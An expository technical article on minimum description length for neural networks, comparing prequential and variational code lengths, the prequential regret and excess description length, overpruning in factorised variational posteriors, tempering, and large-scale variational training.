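Blier and Ollivier encoded the labels of MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits in stages, retraining the network after 8 labels, then after 16, 32 and so on up to 32,768. The first 8 labels take 27 bits. The network trained on those 8 encodes the next 8, and the one trained on 32,768 encodes the last 27,232.

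The network predicts each block of labels before training on it, so memorising earlier labels doesn't shorten the message. The code is short only if the network predicts well from few examples as well as from many. When the message ends, the receiver can train on all the labels to obtain the final network, so the message doesn't need a separate part for the weights.

### The result that changed the debate

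The second collection was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. These are the code lengths for the training labels, in thousands of bits (kbits) or millions (Mbits):

| Code | MNIST: length | MNIST: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: length | CIFAR-10: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no model | 199 kbits | 10% | 166 kbits | 10% |
| 32 bits per weight | over 8.6 Mbits | 98.4% | over 428 Mbits | 92.9% |
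| Compressed weights | over 400 kbits | 98.4% | over 14 Mbits | 93.3% |
| Random subspace | over 9.28 kbits | 90% | over 92.8 kbits | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 kbits | 98.2% | 89.0 kbits | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 kbits | 99.5% | 45.3 kbits | 93.3% |

The lengths marked "over" count the weights but not the corrections to the labels. In the random subspace code, training can move the weights only along a few random directions, which the receiver generates from a shared seed. For MNIST, 290 directions were enough for 90 per cent accuracy, so the weights can be sent as 290 numbers of 32 bits each, or 9,280 bits.

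With the prequential code, the most accurate networks also gave the shortest messages, at 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.91 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.3 for the uniform code. Sending the weights of an accurate CIFAR-10 network, even with heavy compression, takes more than eighty times as many bits as sending the labels without a model. The variational code compresses the labels, but its CIFAR-10 network misclassified a third of the test images.

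The variational and prequential rows describe different networks. For each code, Blier and Ollivier picked the network that gave the shortest message, and the variational code favoured small networks. On CIFAR-10, the prequential code did best with a VGG network of 13 convolutional layers, trained on randomly altered copies of the pictures. They also tested the variational networks with one random draw of the weights, which gives lower accuracy than using the average weights. Picking the best of a few networks after seeing the results adds only a bit or two to the message. As with the earlier codes, the message lengths don't include the information that went into the network designs.

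The size of the gap was surprising because variational training minimises its code length directly and ordinary training doesn't. The (k/2)·log n formula would predict no such gap, but neural networks don't satisfy its assumptions. Blier and Ollivier didn't establish the cause, but one possible cause is a posterior that treats the weights as independent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the variational and prequential codes as the two standard methods for deep networks, and credits Blier and Ollivier with showing that the variational one is often loose.

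Even 45.3 kbits is more than necessary, because a network that is retrained only when the data doubles encodes some labels after seeing as little as half of those available. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, updated the network after every small batch, mixed in earlier examples so that it didn't forget them, and kept adjusting its confidence to match its accuracy so far. Their code lengths were much shorter than the earlier ones.

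### Random labels can't be compressed

Blier and Ollivier cite work from 2017 in which ordinary image networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy on random labels. Training accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned a pattern or memorised noise. To test whether description length does, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST, once with the true labels and once with random ones, minimising the variational code length both times.

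With the true labels, the total code length fell well below that of the uniform code, and about half of it was used to describe the weights. With random labels, the total settled at the length of the uniform code, the bits used for the weights fell to zero, and the network ended up giving all ten labels equal probability. Ordinary training would have let the same network memorise the random labels, but when training also counts the bits for the weights, memorising doesn't reduce the total, because describing the weights takes at least as many bits as memorising saves on the labels.

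A counting argument shows that no other code was likely to do much better. There are Kⁿ ways to give each of n pictures one of K labels, and random labelling makes them all equally likely. But fewer than 2^L bit strings are shorter than L bits, so at most a fraction 2^(−δ) of the labellings can have a code more than δ + 1 bits shorter than the uniform code's n·log₂ K. A code fixed before the labels are drawn therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 21 bits, however it uses the pictures.

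This also sets a lower bound on the description length of a network that has memorised random labels. Anyone who has the pictures and the network can read off all the labels, so describing the network must take at least about 199,000 bits. Overparameterised networks with the same number of weights can therefore be simple or complicated, depending on what they have learned.

### Does a short prequential code mean a simple model or a fast learner?

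Two learning programs can end up with the same perfect rule for ten classes but have very different prequential code lengths. If both guess uniformly until they find the rule, and one finds it after 10 examples and the other after 1,000, their code lengths are 33 and 3,322 bits.

Large networks can overfit when they have seen only a few examples, and encoding the labels they get confidently wrong then takes more bits than guessing would. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier's VGG network did better than the uniform code on new labels after about 1,000 examples, but its total code length didn't fall below the uniform code's until 5,000. They fixed this by letting the sender choose, for each block, how many passes through the data the network should make before encoding it. Sending those choices takes very few bits, and the total fell from 45.3 to 34.9 kbits. Choosing among several different networks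 for each block instead gave 34.6 kbits. They list a final test accuracy of 93.3 per cent in every case, so nearly a quarter of the original code length came from poor predictions after training on few examples, not from the complexity of the final network.

Bornschein and colleagues treat this sensitivity to early learning as an advantage. They made pictures by overlaying three MNIST digits in red, green and blue, with the red digit as the correct answer. One network received only the red channel, another red and green, and a third all three. After training on 100,000 pictures, all three did almost equally well on new ones, but the prequential code for the red-only network was about 300 nats (430 bits) shorter. Nearly all of that difference arose in the first 2,000 examples, while the other networks were learning to ignore the distracting digits. The network with the fewest unnecessary inputs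 could therefore be identified from the code lengths, but not from a test at the end of training.

The two readings are compatible if simplicity is relative to a learner. A learning program defines a code for labellings, just as a prior does, and regularities that the program picks up quickly are the ones with short codewords. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, accept this and write the learning algorithm into their symbol for a model's description length. They use prequential coding to estimate that length, and predict that a network will rely on whichever feature minimises

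L(model) + N · (excess bits per label),

where N is the number of training examples. As with the polynomials, more data can justify a longer description, so a network may move from a simple rule based on colour to a more complicated one based on shape.

They tested this with digits whose colour was a misleading clue and whose edge carried a watermark that was very informative but took many examples to memorise. The networks moved from one feature to the next in the order that the code lengths predicted. More data therefore made the networks more reliable at first, when they switched from colour to shape, but could later make them less reliable, when they switched to the watermark. The test is partly circular, because it measures a feature's complexity by how slowly networks learn it and then predicts that networks will need more data to use it. But the prediction also requires the size of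 the code to balance the gain in predictive accuracy, and the results could have contradicted that.

### Separating the network from its data

The prequential code length covers both the labels and the network. Blier and Ollivier suggest that subtracting the code length of the same labels under the final network leaves the network's share. On a plot of the loss during training, this share is the area between the curve and its final level.

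Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use this difference as a rough estimate but give two reasons why it isn't a proper description length. First, practical codes only give upper limits on the shortest possible lengths, and the difference between two upper limits may not be an upper limit on the true difference. For example, if the shortest descriptions take 1,000 bits for the labels and network together and 700 bits for the labels given the network, the network accounts for 300 bits. Practical codes of 1,050 and 900 bits would give an estimate of only 150. Second, even if a program of the estimated length exists, it might take far too long to produce the network.

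Qiu and colleagues add that the subtraction provides no way to encode and decode the network. Their requential code does, by recording the training batches that a teacher picks from a student network's own output. Finzi and colleagues found that the prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the requential one across four groups of data sets, though both gave similar rankings of how much a network could learn from each data set.

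### A theorem about the regret

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, set out to find a description length that the subtraction does limit. They call the difference the prequential regret:

R = L_preq − L̂,

where L_preq is the prequential code length and L̂ is the code length of the training labels under the final network.

They price the weights with an unusual prior. Imagine keeping the training pictures, drawing new labels for them from whatever process produced the real ones, and training the network again. Repeating this many times gives a distribution T over final weights θ, and weights that turn up with probability p take −log₂ p bits to describe. When training is deterministic, Yang and colleagues prove that, on average,

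R ≥ −log₂ T(θ given the pictures) + KL(P‖Q),

where P is the true distribution of the labels given the pictures, and Q is the distribution that the prequential code uses.

The proof starts from the regret, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the final network gives the labels to the probability that Q gives them. Yang and colleagues assume that the first probability is at least T(labels given the pictures and θ), so substituting this lower bound cannot raise the ratio. By Bayes' rule, the bound equals P(labels given the pictures) divided by T(θ given the pictures). The logarithm then splits into the description length of the weights and a term that averages to the KL divergence. If training keeps some randomness, the same steps give the bits-back description length of the weights.

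The assumption is that the network is at least as confident in its training labels as an observer who knows the final weights, the pictures, the learning program and the process that produced the labels. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold when the network fits its training data almost perfectly and many different labellings would have led to the same weights. It fails if the network underfits or has memorised so much that the weights reveal the labels. Nobody can check the assumption directly for a real network, because T has no formula.

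The theorem also limits a smaller quantity than its wording suggests. With deterministic training, the pictures and labels determine the weights, so the weights' average description length under T is at most the uncertainty in the labels once the pictures are known. If every picture had only one possible label, the weights would always come out the same and would take 0 bits, however complicated the network was. (The assumption would then require the network to give every training label a probability of exactly 1.) For clear photographs, whose labels are nearly certain, most of the regret must therefore belong to the KL term, which measures how far the predictions made during training fell short of the truth, and so measures learning speed. T also depends on the unknown process behind the labels, so no sender and receiver could use it as their code.

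### The regret and the generalisation gap

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the regret tracks the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, using 27 combinations of depth, weight decay and batch size, with four random seeds and five subsets of 15,000 pictures for each combination. They calculated the correlations from the networks that reached at least 85 per cent training accuracy, and took the figures for other measures from an earlier study with the same settings:

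| Measure | Correlation with gap in loss | Correlation with gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated information in the weights about the training set | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Estimated information in the least informative layer's outputs about the pictures | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Best combination of weight and layer information | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The correlations were about as strong for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Three of the networks had a negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on any description length. These three were small and had so much weight decay that they got fewer than a quarter of their training labels right.

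Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. Divided by the number of examples, the regret is the average loss on the blocks minus the final training loss. This can be written as

(loss on the blocks − test loss) + (test loss − training loss),

and the second bracket is the gap in loss itself. The blocks are also new data for the network that encodes them. In these experiments the block sizes grew gradually, so that nearly half of the labels met a network that had already trained on more than half of the data. The regret is thus close to a held-out test made from the training set. The other measures in the table don't have this advantage, and the obvious rival, a single test on some held-back training pictures, isn't among them. The high correlation makes the regret a useful predictor that needs no extra data, but it's weak evidence that short weight descriptions cause good predictions.

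### A bound that appears to allow any test error

Yang and colleagues go on to derive a guarantee about test errors from the regret. They start from a theorem that Avrim Blum and John Langford published in 2003. Take m + n labelled examples and split them at random into m for training and n for testing. Suppose a rule makes a errors on the training examples and b on the test examples. The theorem uses the probability that a random split would put at least b of those a + b errors among the test examples:

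Bucket(m, n, a, b) = Σₜ C(n, t) · C(m, a + b − t) / C(m + n, a + b), for t from b to a + b,

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t things from n. If this probability is below a threshold, the theorem rules out b test errors. Rules with short descriptions have a higher threshold, so the theorem rules out more for them. *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) gives the same formula for training and test sets of equal size.

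The code for rules has to be fixed before the split, but T depends on which pictures end up in the training set. To get round this, Yang and colleagues make the description state the split as well. There are C(m + n, m) possible splits, so the threshold becomes

[δ / (2 · C(m + n, m))] · 2^(−2E[R]/δ),

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails and E[R] is the expected regret.

Whether this rules anything out can be worked out from the two formulas. Take a network with no training errors that gets all n test labels wrong, so that a = 0 and b = n. The sum then has a single term, with t = n:

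C(n, n) · C(m, 0) / C(m + n, n) = 1 / C(m + n, n).

Choosing which n examples to test is the same as choosing which m to train on, so C(m + n, n) equals C(m + n, m). The threshold is therefore the probability 1 / C(m + n, n) multiplied by δ/2, which is less than 1, and by a power of 2 that is at most 1 because the regret isn't negative. The probability is always above the threshold, so the bound doesn't exclude a network that gets every test label wrong. If the number of training errors is a, the probability is C(a + n, n) / C(m + n, n), which is at least as large.

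Five examples can be split into three for training and two for testing in ten ways. If a rule makes exactly two errors on the five examples, the chance that both fall in the test set is 0.1. For a guarantee at 95 per cent confidence, the threshold is at most 0.0025, even if the regret is zero.

The bits for stating the split spoil the guarantee. There are exactly enough of them to allow for a split so unlucky that the network gets every test label wrong. Yang and colleagues' second bound, for training that keeps some randomness, includes the same term and also permits an error on every test label when there are no training errors. So both bounds, as stated, appear to guarantee nothing. Neither the theorem about the regret nor the measured correlations depend on these bounds. Other guarantees based on short descriptions use a code for the weights that doesn't need to state the split.

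### Counting only what helps with new data

If a network memorises 10,000 random labels from ten classes, its prequential code length is about 33,200 bits and its final training loss is zero. The regret is then 33,200 bits, which is reasonable as a measure of everything in the weights but not as a measure of what the network has learned about the world. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the loss on new data instead:

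EDL = L_preq − n · (average test loss).

This excess description length (EDL) is n times the first bracket in the formula for the regret above, so the regret is the EDL plus n times the generalisation gap. For random labels, the average test loss can't fall below 3.32 bits, and the EDL is at most about zero. If the network becomes overconfident and its test loss rises to 5 bits, the EDL is −16,800 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected EDL isn't negative if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. They interpret a negative value as a sign that training has made predictions worse.

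The EDL also equals n times the difference between the average loss during the first pass through the data and the final loss. A training method that learns slowly therefore has a higher EDL than a faster one that reaches the same final network. Donoway and colleagues regard this as a real difference between training methods and advise using the same method throughout a comparison.

They work out what to expect from the EDL in several toy models. In one, a learner considers several rules and a single example shows which is right. Suppose there are eight equally likely rules, and for a certain picture only one of them predicts "yes". If the label turns out to be "yes", it takes 3 bits to send, because the learner gave it a probability of one eighth, and it removes all 3 bits of uncertainty about the rule. A yes-or-no label can therefore carry more than one bit, though not on average: in this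 example the expected amount is 0.54 bits. (Their formal version assumes that only one rule fits the observed label and also that every label has equally many rules behind it. Both can be true only if there are as many labels as rules.)

In another model, a rule saves 1 bit per example but applies to 1 per cent of the data, so it lowers the average test loss by only 0.01 bits. The EDL can therefore be small even if the network has learned something complicated about a few unusual inputs.

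A third model supposes that an ability consists of K separate concepts, each of which the network learns from a single example, saving Δ bits whenever that concept comes up again. After n random examples, the expected EDL is about

Δ · [K(1 − e^(−n/K)) − n·e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts and a saving of 1 bit, this gives:

| Examples | Concepts seen | EDL, bits | EDL per example, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
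| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 39% | 9 | 0.18 |
| 179 | 83% | 53 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 99% | 96 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 0.10 |

The EDL per example rises until the training data has covered most of the concepts, then falls because further examples repeat ones the network has already learned. After ten examples, the EDL is only half a bit although the network has learned roughly ten concepts, so the EDL isn't a description length for the contents of the weights.

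### Teaching an ability or eliciting it

Donoway and colleagues developed the EDL to study fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further on a particular task. Fine-tuning may teach the model something new, or it may elicit an ability it already had but didn't show. The difference matters for safety because people with few resources could elicit a hidden ability using a handful of examples, while teaching a new one takes more data. Accuracy before fine-tuning doesn't separate the two cases, since a model can score zero whether the ability is hidden or missing.

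By their account, if fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has, the EDL per example should fall steadily as the data set grows, because the first few examples establish which existing skills to use. If fine-tuning teaches a new ability, the EDL per example should rise at first, as in the model with many concepts. The format of the answers can obscure this pattern. A model that has to put a set phrase before each answer learns the phrase quickly, which produces an early burst of EDL unrelated to the ability. They therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

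A companion paper reports experiments on language models with 1 to 14 billion weights, using arithmetic and reasoning tasks. The two patterns appeared as predicted, and shuffling the labels brought the EDL close to zero. In the most direct test, the researchers first taught a model a skill such as multiplication in a different notation, so they knew it had the skill before they trained it on the target task. The earlier training changed the pattern on the target task from teaching to eliciting and reduced the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

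A low EDL doesn't prove that an ability was hidden in the model. A new rule that is easy to learn also takes few examples and few bits, and its EDL per example falls from the start too. Telling the two cases apart requires other evidence of how hard the task would be for a similar model that lacks the ability.

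## Why does the bits-back price come out too high for wide networks?

On CIFAR-10, the best variational code took about twice as many bits as the best prequential code. Blier and Ollivier suggest three possible causes for this gap. Training may fail to find the best approximate posterior, the chosen family of distributions may contain nothing close to the exact posterior, or the exact Bayesian code may itself be long. They doubt the prior is the cause, because Gaussian priors of several widths gave similar results.

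Each cause corresponds to one part of the variational code length. If Q is the posterior that training found and Q* is the best one in the family, then

L(Q) = [L(Q) − L(Q*)] + KL(Q*‖exact posterior) − log p(D).

The bracket is the loss from poor optimisation, the divergence is the loss from a family that is too simple, and −log p(D) is the length of the Bayesian mixture code.

If training from a different starting point or building the weights by hand gives a shorter code in the same family, then optimisation had failed to find the shortest code. The Transformer that needed 870 bits when built by hand and 2.8 million after training is a clear example. To test the family, one can keep the prior and the data fixed and allow the noise in different weights to be correlated. The best code can't get longer, and if it gets shorter, the original family's restrictions account for the difference.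 Testing the Bayesian code requires −log p(D), which is easy to calculate only for simple models. It equals the length of a prequential code in which the exact posterior after each label predicts the next one, so it is long only if those predictions are poor.

### Noise that cancels across weights

A simple model shows how many bits independent noise in the weights can add to the description length. A thousand weights feed one output and every input is 1, so the output is the sum of the weights. Each weight has a prior variance of 1/1,000, which gives the output a prior variance of 1. Suppose the data reduce the output's variance to 0.01.

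If the noise is independent and equal in all the weights, each weight's variance also has to fall by a factor of 100. By the formula for a Gaussian weight, this takes ½(0.01 − 1 + ln 100) = 1.81 nats, or 2.6 bits, per weight and about 2,600 bits in total. But the data constrain only the sum. If the sender draws the weights so that their errors cancel, each weight can keep almost all of its prior noise while the sum is precise. Only one direction in weight space has become narrower, so the total is 2.6 bits. (Moving the means takes the same number of bits in both cases.)

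A sender who minimises the whole message wouldn't use 2,600 bits for the weights, though. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) studied almost the same model in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. The best independent noise for each weight depends on that weight's precision (one divided by its variance) when all the others are held fixed. Here that precision is 1,000 from the prior plus 99 from the data, so each weight's variance falls only from 1/1,000 to 1/1,099, and the output keeps a variance of 0.91. The sender therefore needs fewer bits for the weights but more for the corrections.

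The table gives the results for different numbers of weights, always with a total prior variance of 1:

| Weights | Output variance | Weight cost, bits | Extra corrections, bits | Total, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 13.8 | 35.9 | 49.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 3.1 | 65.0 | 68.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 70.7 | 71.1 |

With correlated noise, the total is 3.3 bits for any number of weights. The best independent code for 1,000 weights is therefore about 65 bits too long. The problem shows up in the noisy output but not in the code length for the weights alone, which is close to the correct 2.6 bits.

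This factorised posterior is too narrow in most directions, as people often say such posteriors are. Its variance is 0.91 times the exact variance in the 999 directions that leave the sum unchanged, but 91 times the exact variance along the sum. Odgers and colleagues prove that these ratios always average exactly 1, and that the predictions are on average too uncertain for inputs like the training data. They also fitted the same curve with 16 and with 1,024 adjustable bumps. The exact predictions were very similar, but the factorised posterior gave far too wide a range with 1,024 bumps. They calculated both posteriors directly, without training, so poor optimisation can't explain the difference.

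Hinton and van Camp hoped that training would avoid these extra bits by making the noise independent. Training cannot do this in the model above, because data that constrain a sum always make the exact posterior correlated. A network with hidden units can instead avoid the extra bits by using fewer of those units.

### Switched-off hidden units

In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) trained networks with factorised Gaussian posteriors and 50 hidden units that used tanh, an S-shaped function centred on zero. On a data set of Boston house prices, training switched off 39 of the 50 units. In these units, the weight leading to the output was close to zero with little noise, and the incoming weights had returned to the prior.

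Switching a unit off saves bits because its incoming weights no longer affect the output, so they can take any value. With a standard Gaussian prior, holding the unit's output weight at zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 takes 5.9 bits. The Boston data have 13 inputs, so each unit has 14 incoming weights, including a constant term. If each took 2.8 bits, like the example weight in the bits-back calculation, switching the unit off would remove 39 bits.

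As training went on, the total code length kept falling, but the fit to the training data first improved and then got worse, which is underfitting. To test whether poor optimisation was responsible, Trippe and Turner generated data from a network with known random weights, then started training at those weights with very little noise. Many units still switched off, though fewer when there was more data. Training had started at a good solution and moved away from it, so the underfitting wasn't caused by a failure to find one.

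Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, prove an extreme version for networks with one layer of linear hidden units, when the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled. In any optimal factorised posterior, at most one hidden unit has weights with nonzero means, and if the network is wide enough, none does.

Trippe and Turner suspect that the same effect explains why Blundell and colleagues could remove most of their networks' weights, and why Bayesian compression makes networks so small. Part of the sparsity in such networks may come from how the code accounts for noise, so the sparsity is weak evidence that the task needed few units. But Blundell's networks had low test errors, so switching units off can't have done them much harm.

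Trippe and Turner compared how well different posteriors predict, which doesn't test whether the factorised family makes the code too long. Posteriors with correlated noise within each layer predicted worse than factorised ones on five of six data sets and about equally well on the sixth. A version with fixed, equal noise often did best of all. The code lengths can't be compared because Trippe and Turner tuned a separate prior for each method. The correlated version also lacked a technique that made training less noisy for the others. With the same prior, the best correlated posterior can never have a longer code than the best factorised one.

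### Very wide networks can ignore the data

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) prove in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that, for regression with Gaussian errors, the predictions of the best factorised posterior converge to those of the prior as the layers get wider and the data set stays fixed. This holds for networks of any depth if the activation function is odd, meaning that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output, as with tanh. In an experiment with two data points, at −1 and +1, the average predictions of networks with more than 1,000 hidden units stayed within about 0.01 of the prior's.

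A linear network with one input and M hidden units shows why. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its own weight *a*, and the output layer multiplies the result by a weight *b*. For an input of 1, the output is the sum of the products *ab* over the hidden units. Let the prior variance be 1 for each *a* and 1/M for each *b*, so that the output has variance 1 at any width.

Suppose the output should average 1. If the noise in a unit's two weights, *a* and *b*, is independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages, so at least one unit needs nonzero means for both weights. Zhang and Randrianarisoa calculate that using a single unit takes the fewest nats, √M. If the noise is correlated, all the means can stay at zero. A correlation of 1/√M between *a* and *b* in every unit makes the output average 1 and takes only about half a nat in total.

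| Hidden units | Independent noise, bits | Correlated noise, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 144 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,443 | 0.7 |

The bits that a pattern in the data can save don't increase with the network's width, so in a wide enough network, encoding the weights takes more bits than the pattern saves. Suppose there are 100 examples with an error variance of 1, a typical input of size 1 and a best-fitting slope of 1. By Zhang and Randrianarisoa's threshold, the best factorised posterior doesn't capture this slope once there are more than 10,000 hidden units. A wide network's Bayesian mixture code would still capture it, and would save about 68 bits compared with always predicting zero.

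A long Bayesian code can't explain why the problem gets worse with width, because the code's length, −log p(D), converges as these networks widen. The exact posterior's predictions also converge to a limit that fits the data.

The theorem doesn't always hold for ReLU networks, because a ReLU's average output is positive even under the prior. Shifting every output weight by a tiny amount can therefore change the network's average output, and the shifts add about half a nat in total to the weights' description length at any width. Coker and colleagues use this to construct a data set on which wide ReLU networks don't revert to the prior. On other data sets, their wider ReLU networks generally fitted worse, but it wasn't clear that the cause was the same as in the networks the theorem covers. The bounds are also too loose to apply to networks of ordinary size. With one hidden layer, the guarantee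 holds only when the width is much larger than the square of the number of examples.

### Sending one ordering out of many

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of N units has N! such orderings, and the exact posterior gives them all the same probability. A factorised Gaussian usually concentrates around one of them. If the copies don't overlap, its divergence from the exact posterior then includes log₂ N! bits that only specify an ordering. For 100 units, this is about 525 bits. With tanh units, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit also leaves the function unchanged, which can add another bit per unit.

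Unlike independent noise, the choice of ordering has no effect on the predictions. The bits it adds are also too few to explain much of the gap on CIFAR-10. A single layer would need around 4,100 units for the orderings to account for all 43,700 bits, and Blier and Ollivier's best variational codes came from small networks. The added bits do slightly strengthen the tendency of training to switch units off, because switched-off units are interchangeable. For Trippe and Turner's network, switching off 39 of 50 units reduces the bits for the ordering from 214 to 60.

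Some networks also have continuous symmetries, such as rotations of the weights in pruned language models. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* reports that exploiting these symmetries saves up to 5 to 7 per cent of the model's size.

### Turning down the weight cost

A common remedy is to multiply the description length of the weights by a number T below 1, or equivalently to multiply that of the corrections by κ = 1/T. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2025) reports a test of this on an image network with more than a million weights, adapted to 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. All the weights had the same noise, an even simpler family than the factorised one. With κ set to the number of weights divided by the number of examples, the network classified 87.3 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 28.6 per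 cent at κ = 1.

The 28.6 per cent solution had the shorter code by the ordinary variational measure. Both solutions belong to the same family, so a better training algorithm would not have helped. The same thing happened with the peptide network in 1993.

Many researchers connect this remedy with the cold posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues described it in 2020, when they found that networks predict better if the posterior is sharpened by raising it to the power 1/T. A cold posterior sharpens the prior as well as the likelihood, whereas turning down the weight cost, known as tempering, strengthens only the likelihood. Odgers and colleagues show that in linear regression, cooling keeps the exact posterior's mean and narrows the spread around it, while tempering also moves the mean.

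Their experiments suggest that cooling partly makes up for independent noise. With 1,024 weights, the best temperature was much lower than with two, and the cooled predictions closely matched the exact ones. For inputs unlike the training data, the best temperature was often above 1. But a simple family can't be the whole explanation, because Wenzel and colleagues drew samples from the posterior without assuming that the weights were independent, and cooling still helped. Other researchers blame poor priors, a wrong model of the errors, or training on altered copies of the same pictures. If the exact posterior predicts badly for any of these reasons, the Bayesian code is long too, and a richer family would not shorten it. This remains unresolved for image networks of practical size.

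Tempering can't fully undo the effects of independent noise either. Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) found in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* that the two parts of the objective stay in balance in wide networks only if the weight cost is rescaled by the ratio of examples to hidden units. Zhang and Randrianarisoa tested rules of this kind on linear networks with up to 268 million hidden units. For their test input, the exact posterior had a mean of 1.03 and a variance of 0.25. With T proportional to 1/√M, a suitable constant gave the correct mean, but the variance stayed at the prior's 0.5. With T proportional to 1/M, they could match the variance, but the mean was 2.05, the same as with no prior. They prove that no rule of this form matches both the mean and the variance.

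### Why the reduced total is no longer a code length

Harvey and colleagues point out that multiplying the corrections by κ is the same as pretending to have κ copies of the data. The reduced total is therefore the length of a message that describes the weights once and sends the same labels κ times, divided by κ.

Suppose the weights take 100,000 bits to describe, the corrections take 500 bits, and κ is 1,000. The reduced total is 600 bits, far below the about 3,300 bits needed to send 1,000 ten-class labels without a model. But a receiver who wants the labels once still needs all 100,500 bits.

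The earlier example of the four coins shows that no other code can achieve the reduced lengths. If the weight cost counts for half, the best choice of Q gives 0.87 bits for a single heads, and also 0.87 bits for a single tails. These lengths correspond to probabilities of 0.55 each, which add up to 1.1, so they break Kraft's inequality. In general, the smallest possible reduced total is

−T log (average over the prior of p(D given w)^(1/T)).

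When T is below 1, this length is shorter than −log p(D) for every data set, unless all the weights give the data the same probability. The probabilities behind the Bayesian code already add up to 1, so no code can be shorter than it for every data set.

A posterior still has a valid code length if it was trained with the description length of the weights scaled down in the objective. But the sender must count that description length in full, which usually makes the message much longer than the training objective implies.

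### Large networks trained variationally

In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) set out to refute the belief that these methods fail on large networks. They introduced IVON and usually counted the description length of the weights in full. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, IVON reached 77.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.2 for AdamW, a standard training algorithm, and 76.6 for plain gradient descent. They also trained a language model with the GPT-2 design and 773 million weights. Its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, was 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW.

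Optimisation still matters. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) trained a smaller GPT-2 with a version of IVON that corrects for randomness in the training steps. Perplexity dropped as soon as the correction began, although tripling the number of examples per step gave similar results for the same computation. IVON can also be unstable. It broke down in 14 of 20 runs on a network with only 83 weights in a test by *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method.

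Good accuracy doesn't mean that IVON has found a short code. Other successors apply IVON to answering questions about pictures, as in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025), or to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as in work by Cong and colleagues and by Venkatkrishna and colleagues. All this work mainly reports accuracy, perplexity or the quality of the model's confidence, rather than code length.

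The published settings allow a rough estimate of the bits-back code length for one of Shen and colleagues' networks, which had 272,000 weights and classified 92.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. IVON sets each weight's noise from a running average of the curvature. This average started at 0.5 and changed so slowly that about 13.5 per cent of the starting value remained after 200,000 steps. Unless the measured curvature was mostly negative, the average ended at about 0.07 or more, while the prior corresponds to a curvature of 0.0002. Each weight's variance was then at most about 1/340 of the prior's, so encoding the weights takes at least 3.5 bits each, or about 950,000 bits in total. Encoding the 50,000 training labels without a model takes only 166,000 bits.

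By this estimate, the network is accurate but its posterior gives a very poor code for the labels. The sender could get a much shorter code by holding the last layer's weights near zero, so that every class gets almost the same probability, and leaving the other weights at the prior. Shen and colleagues' tests of the starting noise are consistent with this. Training worked well when they started with a standard deviation of about 0.006, but when they started with about 0.13, the network ended up giving all ten classes equal probability. IVON's success on this task therefore seems to depend on starting with little noise and stopping far from the shortest code.

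With a larger data set, a model can save enough bits on the data to offset the bits needed to describe more weights. The same calculation for the 773-million-weight GPT-2 again gives about 3.5 bits per weight, or 2.7 billion bits. Saving one bit on each of 2.7 billion different tokens, the short pieces of text that the model predicts, would offset this. Training used 49.2 billion tokens, counting repeats, so a language model of this size may well compress its training text even with independent noise.

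## How many bits per weight does a trained language model need?

The estimate of 3.5 bits per weight for GPT-2 depends mostly on how much noise IVON started with, so it's a poor guide to how many bits the model needs. The (k/2)·log n formula doesn't help either, because many settings of a neural network's weights give the same function, and the loss has no curvature in the directions that lead from one such setting to the next. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models of this kind. It uses the volume of the weight settings that are nearly as good as the best, instead of curvature.

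### Counting bits by volume

Let V(ε) be the volume of all the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, it follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number, the multiplicity.

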